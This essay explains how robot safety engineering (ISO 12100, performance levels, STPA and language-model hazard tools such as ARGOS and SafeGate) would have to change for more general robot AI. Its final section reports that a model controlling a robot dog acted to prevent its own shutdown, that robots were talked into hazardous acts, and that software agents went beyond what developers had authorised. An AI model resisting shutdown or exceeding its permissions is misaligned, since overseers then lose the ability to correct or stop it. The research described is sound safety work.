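# How artificial general intelligence would change the safety requirements for robots

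## How robots are made safe today, and what a more general AI would add

Robot safety engineering, which tries to keep robots from injuring people, developed mostly around factory arms that repeat a programmed movement behind a fence. Because the movement is programmed, the engineer who certifies an arm knows in advance what it will do, and can therefore list what might go wrong and guard against each hazard.

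Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. No robot runs on one. Some robots now run on AI models that take instructions in ordinary language and attempt tasks nobody programmed, and a manufacturer can load a newer model into a robot it has already sold. An AGI could be installed in the same way. The robot's body and safety assessment would then date from a time when it did much less.

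### The procedure for any machine

The basic procedure for making robots safe comes from ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that applies to all machinery. The edition in force is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). A revision is under way, but ISO's member bodies voted down the second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The German standards body lists a newer draft, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), with public comment open until 14 September 2026. AI is among the points in dispute, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, reported a debate over whether the standard should even use the term. The order of steps in the procedure is the same in the 2010 edition and the rejected draft.

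Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an arm that lifts brake discs off a conveyor and stacks them on a rack. The designer first defines the machine's limits, which include its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use that follows the instructions, which here means stacking discs up to a certain weight in a hall with trained staff. ISO limits foreseeable misuse to uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed disc without stopping the machine. The designer need not consider illegal misuse, but must consider cyberattacks that affect safety. The limits also include the space the machine can reach, its expected lifetime, and the people who may come near it, including visitors and children.

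The designer next lists the hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as the moving arm, a dropped disc or a live cable. To do this, the designer considers each stage of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and everything people do at it, including setting it up, feeding it, clearing jams and cleaning. The list has to cover both normal operation and malfunction. The 2025 draft adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" to the causes of malfunction, which also include power disturbances and damaged floors.

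The designer then estimates the risk in each hazardous situation from how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people are near the hazard, how likely the triggering event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. Much of this is judgement, and the ISO standard says that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate. It also warns that a clean accident record does not prove that the risk is low.

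If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order. The designer first changes the design, for example by using a weaker motor, a lighter arm, or a gap too narrow for a hand. Safeguards such as fences and light curtains come second, for hazards that design could not remove. Warnings and instructions come last, and may not be used in place of a better design or a guard. Design comes first because only design can remove a hazard altogether and its effects tend to last, whereas safeguards break, workers bypass them, and people ignore instructions. A small motor also limits the robot's speed no matter what software it runs.

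Some makers of new robots apply the first step literally. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, mounts its long-armed robots on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics. In a Wall Street Journal article by John Keilman, which Mint carried in summer 2026, Dexmate's co-founder said the robots will not fall. After each such change the designer repeats the process, since a new fence can create a new place where somebody could be trapped.

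Narrower standards add to this one and take precedence where they differ from it. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, typically fixed arms, including those that share a workspace with people (ELE Times, *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*). It was the first major revision since 2011, and its main purpose was to state functional-safety requirements more explicitly (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025). ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants, wearable aids to movement and machines that carry people. Neither was written for general-purpose humanoids. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the key standards lag behind the technology.

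### Safety functions and performance levels

A fence works without electricity, but many other safeguards rely on electrical control equipment. For example, when a laser scanner detects a person's leg, a controller processes the signal and a relay cuts power to the motors. Engineers call this kind of protective action a safety function. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such equipment working correctly when needed, including when components fail.

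Another standard, ISO 13849-1, sets the rules for designing safety functions. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), summarises them. The designer must write down what event triggers each function, what reaction must follow and how quickly the machine must reach a safe state. The specification must also cover what happens when the power fails, which function takes priority if two conflict, and under what conditions the machine may restart. For the disc-stacking arm, the trigger might be a person crossing a line on the floor, and the reaction might be a full stop with the brakes on.

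Each safety function also needs a performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliably it must work. The risk estimate fixes the grade, as BSI (2023), the British standards body, explains, so a crushing hazard that people meet every hour calls for a higher level than a pinched finger once a year. Every grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the ranges, which translate into years of non-stop running as follows:

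| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years of non-stop running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 |

The figures in years are averages over many machines and don't guarantee how long any one machine will run without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running around the clock, each with a stop function that only just meets level d, would have about nine dangerous failures a year in total. Such a failure injures somebody only if a person needs the stop before anyone finds the fault.

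Engineers can defend numbers like these because safety functions are simple, with components whose failure rates are known and software that does very little. Under the 2023 edition, complex components cannot count as "well-tried", and DGUV notes that the edition's chapter on software contains no specific requirements for AI. The chapter therefore has no method written for manufacturers who want to use a neural network as the safety function.

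### What runs a robot in 2026

In most current robot designs, the AI that carries out tasks is separate from the safety functions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), shows how the parts fit together. An embodied reasoning model, called ER 2, takes the user's request, observes the room, works out the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, carries out each step. Beneath them, ordinary controllers compare the requested motion with sensor readings and drive the joints accordingly.

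*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the Google DeepMind robotics team's report on the preceding generation, gives the example of a user who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then decides what to pack. It calls the VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a web search, and passes it an instruction such as "put the rain jacket in the luggage". The VLA divides that into movements of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and may divide those into motions as small as closing the gripper. The reasoning model checks that each step has succeeded before starting the next. Nobody at the factory listed rain jackets in advance, and the model chose the jacket using a forecast that the robot's designer never saw.

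The 2026 generation can do much more with the body. Parada describes Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it in a bin on the bottom shelf of a rack. The same robot can use a five-fingered hand to tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Jobs can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and several robots can work on the same job. These are the developer's own demonstrations, and Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster and are some way from human-level dexterity.

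The announcement reports that a smaller version of the VLA, which runs on the robot without a network connection, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed body within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Models and bodies have become separate products, so a year after a certifier examines a robot, little but its hardware may be the same. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers, with the cloud services that deliver updates at the top and the sensors, actuators and power supply at the bottom. It calls the bottom layer, which a software update cannot replace, the last line of defence against physical harm.

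According to Parada, ER 2 can also detect people nearby, call a safety tool and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind supports the claim with benchmark results. In a demonstration, this might look the same as the scanner and relay on the factory arm. But a benchmark score doesn't measure the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and the announcement gives no performance level for the stop. A manufacturer whose risk assessment calls for level d would therefore still want the scanner.

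Models built specially for robots may not remain the norm. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, written for a Google DeepMind policy publication in November, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) reported that general-purpose frontier models were showing an "astonishing ability" to run robots, citing Google's work with Gemini Hydrogen. If that continues, every new general model could be used to control robots, even if its developers gave robots little thought.

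### Where robots work, and how reliably

Most working robots have none of this. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and most deployed robots still do a single job, such as spraying cars or assembling circuit boards, repeatedly. Humanoids are much rarer, with about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of roughly 82,000 for 2026. The more versatile AI robots, whatever their shape, "remain glitchy".

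Humanoids that have jobs still tend to work under the same precautions as older robots. Mint reported that the robots Agility, an Oregon company, has placed in an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Manufacturers say they know of nobody whom a humanoid has killed or seriously hurt. That is only mildly encouraging, because a small number of robots kept behind barriers would be unlikely to hurt anyone anyway. In public, one humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child at a performance in China. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg). Cutting the power makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. ISO's experts are working on a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, and expect to publish it by mid-2028.

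Reliability is a much nearer obstacle than any that requires an AGI. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it will still make 100 mistakes. Those mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

A robot that makes 100 mistakes a day makes about four an hour if they are spread over 24 hours, while a safety function at performance level d must have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The two figures measure different things, since a mistake such as dropping a towel hurts nobody, but comparing them gives a rough idea of the gap. For the robot to reach the level d rate through the AI's behaviour alone, no more than about one mistake in four million could be dangerous. That is a strong reason to treat the AI as a component that will make errors and to use something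 else to catch them.

### What "more general" could mean

Researchers disagree about which tasks an AI must do to count as AGI, how well it must do them, and whether any existing system already qualifies. In robotics, they also disagree about whether AGI must include physical skill. Under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks, an AI could qualify without being able to tie a shoelace. Parada, however, calls Gemini Robotics 2 a milestone on the way to "solving AGI in the physical world", which makes physical skill part of the goal.

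The timing is no clearer, even for the more modest goal of useful robots. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years, but that three years earlier he would have answered "probably not in my lifetime". Morgan Stanley's researchers project a billion humanoids by 2050, the sort of number that Rachman and colleagues consider wildly speculative.

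For a safety engineer, knowing which property of a robot has changed is more useful than knowing when artificial general intelligence will arrive. "More general" can refer to the breadth of tasks a robot takes on, the quality of its judgement, or its independence from human direction. Existing robots can have one of these properties without another. A robot mower works alone for hours but only cuts grass. A humanoid that a person steers from the next room can attempt many tasks, though it has little independence.

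Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat independence, or autonomy, as a matter of how much a robot depends on human help to carry out a task, recover from trouble and keep operating. The ISO procedure relies on that help more than it may appear to. An emergency stop, by definition, begins with a single human action, and the estimated risk is lower when people are aware of the danger and able to step back. A robot that works overnight in an empty warehouse may be safer because nobody is nearby, but one that works alone with a frail care home resident poses the same hazards as before, without a supervisor. A more independent robot therefore needs more automatic protection, including reliable detection of people, a safe way to abandon a task partway through, and some means of calling for help. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding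 necessary assistance can undermine safety.

Better judgement ought to reduce risk. A robot that understands why a toddler near a hot oven is in danger will cause fewer emergencies than one that merely avoids collisions. But a safety assessment may not be able to give much credit for this. Judgement can't prevent a knee joint from breaking, and a 90 kg humanoid falls just as hard however intelligent its controller is. The credit also has to rest on measurement, which is difficult when the errors that matter are rare. A robot may also do harm with every part in working order, because it chose badly. Feng and colleagues describe how the field has widened in response, from functional safety to the physical safety of people who work beside robots, and then to what they call behavioural safety.

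The breadth of a general AI affects the procedure from its first step. Both versions of ISO 12100 define a machine as a set of linked parts joined together "for a specific application", and the limits, hazards and risk estimates all follow from that application. The standard uses "task" to mean something a person does at or near the machine. It hardly needs a word for the machine's own tasks, because the designer has settled those at the start. Suppose the disc-stacking arm were given a model that accepts any request and moved to a kitchen, where it might hold a knife, a pan of hot oil or somebody's wrist. The arm would be no stronger or faster than before, but most of what could go wrong would be missing from the list of hazards, which the engineer finished when the arm shipped.

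## What happens to hazard analysis when the list of tasks is open

Most of the ISO procedure would still work if the disc-stacking arm were moved to a kitchen. Once "pan of hot oil" is on the list of hazards, an engineer can estimate how badly it might burn someone and choose a safer design over a warning label. The difficulty is in the earlier step of finding the hazards, because if the intended use is "whatever the owner asks for", the engineer has no definite list of tasks to check.

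Risk assessment for industrial robots now depends more on ISO 12100. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 had six paragraphs of fairly prescriptive guidance on identifying hazards and assessing risk, and the 2025 edition replaced them with a single requirement to assess risk according to ISO 12100. But *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that ISO 12100 and similar standards lack guidelines for assessing intelligent robots.

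The same difficulty affects AI systems that have no body. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can anticipate the hazards of an AI with a specific function from that function and its environment, but that for a general-purpose system, engineers would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every environment.

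A company could keep the list closed by selling a home robot for laundry and dishes only and making it refuse everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such limits remove some hazards altogether. An AI that gives medical advice, for example, never needs to explain how to make chemical weapons. But the ISO procedure also covers foreseeable misuse, and people will predictably ask a robot with hands to do other tasks. A closed list also removes most of the reason to buy a general robot.

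### Half a million combinations

Invented numbers can show how fast the work grows. Suppose a palletising arm, which stacks boxes for shipping, has one task, three types of box and four operating modes, such as normal running and cleaning. That makes 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, which an engineer who spends ten minutes on each would finish in two hours. Suppose a home robot has 50 tasks, 200 objects, 5 kinds of person around it and 10 situations, such as a power cut or a visitor at the door. That makes 50 × 200 × 5 × 10 = 500,000 combinations, which would take the same engineer more than 40 years of full-time work.

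This calculation is rough. Many of the combinations are absurd, and folding a towel carries much the same risk as folding a sheet, so a sensible engineer would group them and might get down to a few hundred. However, the calculation counts only one object at a time. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning agents, but together they give off toxic gas. Two hundred objects make 19,900 pairs, and counting those would bring the total to nearly 50 million.

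Grouping tasks also requires a list of them, and a robot that takes any instruction doesn't have one. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to conventional hazard analysis, which starts from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". It argues that the risks become impossible to list in full when a user's sentence can create a new function.

### Harm without a collision

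Even an engineer with a complete list of tasks could miss hazards by looking mainly for collisions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Misalignment means that a robot acts against people's values although its user meant no harm, and adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack the robot. Contextual hazards, where safety depends on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state, are the hardest for a list-based method to handle.

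Some contextual hazards concern physical safety, which Sinha and colleagues define as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. An engineer can describe such states by position, speed and force, and control theory offers well-tested ways to avoid them. Other hazards concern semantic safety, where the harm depends on what things mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, leaving a blanket on a space heater, and giving a one-year-old an uncut blueberry. The blueberry's size, weight and position would be the same if an adult were about to eat it, so those measurements alone can't identify the hazard.

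Sinha and colleagues place the two kinds on a spectrum, according to how much context the judgement needs and how long the harm takes to occur. A robot arm that swings into somebody's face does harm at once, whoever the person is. A blanket left on a cold heater does no harm until somebody switches the heater on, perhaps weeks later, when the robot is in another room.

The best-known numerical limits for robots that work near people apply to collisions. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, distinguishes a brief knock, from which the body can recoil, from a contact that traps part of the body. For brief knocks, as Gao and colleagues explain, it relates the robot's speed to limits on force or pressure, using the moving mass, the area of contact and the stiffness of the body part. These limits apply only when the robot touches somebody,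 so a robot could slowly hand a toddler a knife, handle first, without exceeding any of them.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of physical AI, also use the example of the knife and the toddler. They claim that existing standards cover only cases with "immediate harm on impact". This describes the contact limits fairly but is too strong a claim about all the standards. ISO 12100 isn't limited to collisions, and nothing in it prevents an engineer from adding "gives knife to toddler" to the list. But the engineer would have no numerical limit to design to, and a force sensor in the arm would register nothing unusual. The engineer would also have to think of the knife, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such cases.

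### A pan of hot oil

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from the harm to prevent and the commands that could cause it. Older methods break a machine into components and examine how each might fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that these methods miss accidents in which every component does its job. They describe a ferry service in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars would not start when the boats reached port. Every device had worked as designed, including the rental company's anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as the cars did on the ferries.

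STPA has four steps. Suppose a parent asks a wheeled home robot to carry a pan of hot oil from the hob to a worktop across the kitchen while a toddler plays on the floor.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent, here a burn and a fire, and then the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than ISO does. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and that the system doesn't have to enter to do its job. ISO would call the pan of oil a hazard, but STPA would not, because the robot cannot do the job without holding the pan. The STPA hazards are that oil leaves the pan near a person, and that the child can reach the pan.

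The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. The parent instructs the reasoning model, which calls the VLA, which sends movement commands to the joint controllers. Camera images and joint positions travel the other way. A laser scanner also sends data to a safety controller that can stop the wheels. The diagram already shows a weakness, since the safety controller receives the distance to the child but no information about what the robot is carrying.

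In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four. The table applies them to the command that most people would consider safest, "stop":

| How a command can be unsafe | "Stop", when the robot is carrying hot oil |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when safety requires it | The child runs in front of the robot, which drives into her |
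| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | The robot brakes hard, and oil slops over the rim onto the child |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts braking only when the child is at its wheels, and so has to brake hard |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot sets off with the child still beside it, or stands for twenty minutes holding hot oil within her reach |

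The second row is the least familiar from factory work, but a rough calculation shows that it is realistic. When a pan slows down, the surface of the oil tilts, with a slope equal to the deceleration divided by gravity. A robot moving at 1 m/s that has to stop within 25 cm must decelerate at 2 m/s², which gives a slope of about 0.2. In a pan 24 cm across, the oil then rises about 2.4 cm at the front edge, enough to spill if it starts 2 cm below the rim, and a sudden jolt can send it higher.

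At half the speed, the robot can stop within the same 25 cm at a quarter of the deceleration, and the oil rises only about 6 mm. The robot therefore has to slow down before anyone needs it to stop, so something must detect the hot oil when the robot picks up the pan.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. According to Thomas, accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process it controls is wrong. Here, the safety controller might treat every load alike. The pan might hide the child from the camera, or the reasoning model might treat the oil as cold because somebody turned off the burner a minute earlier. The parent might also see the child running and shout "stop!", making the robot stop when stopping is unsafe.

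The analyst derives requirements from these scenarios. The robot should carry hot liquids slowly and with a lid on, and wait if a child is in the way. If something interrupts the job, the robot should put the pan down out of the child's reach. It needs power and a working arm to do this, so the usual remedy of cutting power to the motors would make matters worse, even for a robot that cannot fall over.

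*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) also treats stopping as a possible source of trouble. Negri, who heads robot safety at Amazon Robotics, applied STPA to a robot that carries goods around Amazon's warehouses at up to 2 m/s. Three of the nine unsafe control actions Negri found were stop commands that were missing, late or too long. In one scenario, 50 robots run on a system designed for 20. Although no component has failed, the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds, long enough for a robot at full speed to travel 36 cm.

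In Negri's analysis, a stop that lasts too long delays work in the warehouse, but in the kitchen it leaves hot oil next to a toddler. The command is the same in both places, and only somebody who knows what the robot is carrying can tell which result to expect. Negri presented the framework as still in development, with trials on real robots yet to come.

STPA produces a lot of paperwork even for the warehouse robot, which has one job. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that analyzing a small system with five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The kitchen example covered one command and one load, and a general robot would need the same analysis for knives, medicines and everything else in the house.

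Neural networks make the third step harder too. STPA assumes that the analyst can pick out individual commands, but Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that a network trained by trial and error has no separate parts that correspond to them. Analysing every possible state and action at once quickly becomes intractable. As a workaround, they divided a simulated delivery drone's flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, then looked for failures in each phase by varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delay. They acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee. The method also relies on every flight having roughly the same phases, but a general-purpose robot's errands don't all follow the same phases.

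### Using language models to find hazards

If AI opens the list of tasks, it might also help to analyse them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can work through hundreds of loss scenarios without getting bored. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through the STPA checklist of unsafe control actions, leaving practitioners to review the results. Two systems from 2026 apply language models to open instructions. ARGOS, by Chen and colleagues, writes safety requirements for engineers, while SafeGate checks each command before the robot acts on it.

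ARGOS starts from a short scenario, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. Software picks out the risk factors, here "child" and "delivery", and looks up their physical attributes in expert-written rules. A child, for instance, is unpredictable and can change direction quickly. The language model then works out how up to three factors could combine to cause harm. In a second stage, it receives extracts from safety standards and a list of the robot's capabilities, such as its maximum deceleration, and writes a requirement that the robot could meet.

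In the soup scenario, ARGOS found that an emergency stop could make the soup slosh out and scald the child, which is the problem in the second row of the table. It proposed limiting deceleration whenever the robot carries something hot. That requirement is useful, but it lengthens the stopping distance, and somebody still has to decide how much collision risk to accept to reduce the risk of a burn.

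Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored a sample of 108 from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare risks, ARGOS averaged 7.26 out of 10, compared with 6.43 for the same language model with a plain prompt. A prompt that told the model to reason through the physics step by step scored 5.29. The reviewers called some of the output from this prompt "correct nonsense" because it was logical but repetitive. In one case, it gave six versions of the risk that somebody might slip.

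The reviewers' scores for each method typically varied by two points or more, so the lead over the plain prompt is suggestive at best. More basically, the reviewers judged only the hazards that each method found. Nobody had a full list of the hazards in each scenario, so the scores cannot show how many ARGOS missed. An AI judge gave scores about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did, which is a reason not to rely on one language model to grade another's safety analysis.

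ARGOS also depends on the experts' rules. In one scenario with a rose and a balloon, it retrieved the attribute "thorn" and so identified that thorns could burst the balloon at any speed, whereas a simpler method only produced an instruction to move slowly. Experts now list the properties of things instead of tasks. That list is probably shorter, but somebody still has to write it. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant to human experts.

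SafeGate comes from Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. For each command, a language model fills in a table with 12 cells. It considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for four kinds of hazard:

- physical hazards, such as heat or sharp edges
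- psychological hazards, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational hazards, where the task exceeds what the robot can do safely
- consequential hazards, where the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind, such as an object that someone could trip over

If the command is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the third level should reveal that nobody has told the robot how old the daughter is.

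SafeGate then matches each hazard to a library of human-written templates that state how to prevent it. It decides by fixed rules, rejecting a command if a severe hazard has no remedy and asking for help if critical information is missing. If a hazard matches no template, SafeGate asks the user to create one. That is more cautious than guessing, but it makes a householder responsible for part of the hazard analysis.

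Obi and colleagues tested the gate on a benchmark of 230 synthetic commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous. They compared it with two language models working alone and with two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands on which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
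| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot ask |

SafeGate ran on GPT-4o in this test, so comparing the first two rows shows what its structure adds to the same model. It accepted far more of the safe commands without letting any unsafe ones through. The right response to an ambiguous command is to ask, but the last column shows that SafeGate asked only slightly more than a quarter of the time. Obi and colleagues say the gate could resolve some of the remaining cases by reasoning, but concede that its handling of ambiguous commands needs more work.

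The benchmark had 100 unsafe commands, and a system that accepts none of them could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulator, but every task was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored the same. The tests on a real robot gave only qualitative results.

While the robot carries out an approved command, SafeGate keeps checking the conditions from its templates. If any condition fails, it halts the robot and then rejects every further action. If the robot were holding a pan of hot oil, this stop would last too long.

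Tools like these need a hazard analysis of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and finds hazards such as rules that change between runs and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An engineer who relied on such a report might never learn that a hazard was missing from it.

### Starting from the body

A manufacturer cannot know everything that owners will ask for, but it knows the robot's body in detail before the first one ships. Hazard analysis can therefore start from what the body can reach, lift, operate and carry, whatever the AI does with it, instead of from a list of tasks. The body's limits apply to every task, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a robot that can lift only 2 kg cannot pick up a 10 kg pot and drop it on someone.

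The analysis would also cover sensors. Sinha and colleagues argue that hardware limits how much software can do for safety, because a robot cannot reason about hazards that its sensors don't detect. Their example is a robot that serves spoiled milk because it has no sense of smell. The same robot would not notice a gas leak.

Energy looks like a convenient measure of how much harm a robot's body can do. A robot of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv², so an 80 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has ½ × 80 × 1.5² = 90 joules (J), about as much as a 9 kg weight dropped one metre. An engineer can design padding and speed limits around this figure. Feng and colleagues list energy among the quantities that ISO/TS 15066 limits.

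But the robot's kinetic energy no longer limits the harm it can do once it starts to use things. A litre of oil at 180°C releases roughly 250,000 J as it cools to 40°C. If the robot opens the valve of a 3-kilowatt gas burner without lighting it, the gas that escapes in an hour contains about 10.8 million J of chemical energy, or 120,000 times the robot's kinetic energy. The gas would have to build up and ignite to hurt anyone. Many hobs shut off the supply when there is no flame, but the robot's designer cannot count on every kitchen having one that does.

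The designer could respond by listing what the hand can operate, such as knobs, switches, child locks and power tools. This list is still much shorter than a list of tasks, and it suggests useful design changes, such as a gripper that cannot turn a gas valve. How much the list leaves out depends on the hand. With a two-flat-fingered gripper it leaves out a great deal, with the five-fingered hand on the humanoid Apollo 2 much less, and with a hand as good as a person's it would leave out almost nothing in a house built for people.

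The method therefore works best for robots whose makers keep them weak or clumsy on purpose. Those limits also rule out useful tasks, since a robot that cannot hold a knife cannot chop onions. But the method gives the analyst a sound rule for updates, which is to assume that the robot may one day do anything its hand can do. A robot may be physically able to turn on the gas from the day it leaves the factory, but first try it three years later, after an update installs a new AI model.

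### How much a short list can cover

There is a good case that the half a million combinations exaggerate the problem, because they matter only to someone who starts from tasks. STPA starts from losses and has never required a complete list of faults. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) recommends starting with a small number of broad scenarios and adding detail only where the analyst can't find a solution. People get hurt at home in fairly few ways, such as burns, cuts, falls, choking and poisoning. An analyst could work through these and write rules that apply to every task. For example, "Keep liquids above 60°C out of children's reach" covers oil, soup and boiling jam, including any of these the analyst hadn't thought of.

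Bloomfield and Rushby think analysts can often anticipate the hazards of an AI by asking what a careless or malicious person would do in its place. This is a promising start for a kitchen, where the accidents that careless cooks cause are well known. But a robot may also make mistakes that no cook would. Gao and colleagues also caution that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model of the system.

A short list of losses is therefore achievable, and it answers much of the objection from arithmetic. Enforcing the rules is harder. The rule about hot liquids might need only a heat sensor and a distance sensor, but "give a small child nothing she could choke on" requires something, probably another AI, that can recognise a blueberry and judge a child's age. Sinha and colleagues similarly conclude that the guardrails around a general robot may need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's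 range of tasks.

The other argument against pessimism is that a more general AI could notice hazards that no engineer wrote down. At any moment, the robot only has to examine the combination in front of it, not every possible one. A more general cleaning robot might move the blanket that a robot with no concept of a heater will leave in place. SafeGate's results give this argument some support, since a language model found hazards in commands that the fixed constraints of SELP and RoboGuard let through.

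A safety check provides weaker support if the same model planned the task. A model that doesn't associate blueberries with choking will decide to put them on the child's plate and then approve its own plan. A model may also recognise a hazard but fail to act on it. Better judgement changes what people ask robots to do, too. Few parents would let one of today's robots carry hot oil past a toddler, but they might allow it with a robot that had already done so a hundred times without spilling any.

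## When the cause of harm is a decision rather than a breakdown

A parent who lets a robot carry hot oil past a toddler relies on the robot's parts to work and on its controller to make good decisions. Functional safety deals with the parts and covers two kinds of fault.

Random hardware faults happen when a part wears out or breaks. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but a manufacturer can test thousands of relays and publish a failure rate, and performance levels depend on rates like these. Systematic faults are mistakes in the design, the software or the manual. Every robot of the model has the mistake from its first day, and it causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

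Suppose a home robot has a laser scanner on its front that stops the wheels if a person comes within half a metre. It is a random fault if a relay in the scanner's circuit sticks, and a systematic fault if the designer mounted the scanner so high that its beam passes over a baby on the floor.

With a capable controller, harm can also come from a choice. The AI may make that choice itself, for instance by driving backwards down a busy hallway to get through sooner, because the scanner then never stops it. A user may mislead the robot, for instance by telling it that a person in the hallway is a shop dummy. Or an intruder may take control through the manufacturer's servers and drive the robot at someone. In each case, the scanner, relay and motors could all be working perfectly. "Choice" here means only that the controller picked this action over others because of its goal and what it had detected,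 which doesn't require malice or awareness.

These are partly systematic faults, since a good design would have covered the robot's back and locked the server. But engineers usually assume that the conditions for a systematic fault arise by themselves, as when a baby happens to lie below the beam. An intruder deliberately looks for the blind spot, and a controller trained to finish jobs quickly can drift towards it. Sinha and colleagues' categories of misalignment and adversarial actors cover many of the same causes, but they don't show how those causes affect failure rates.

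### What present models have done

Because no AGI exists, the evidence comes from weaker systems, mostly in tests. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and his colleagues talked robots run by language models into hazardous acts. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model running a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. In 2026, AI agents working only in software at leading laboratories went beyond what their developers had authorised, as OpenAI acknowledged in its August report on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

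A result of 3 in only 10 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so it shows that the behaviour can happen on a real robot but gives only a rough idea of how often.

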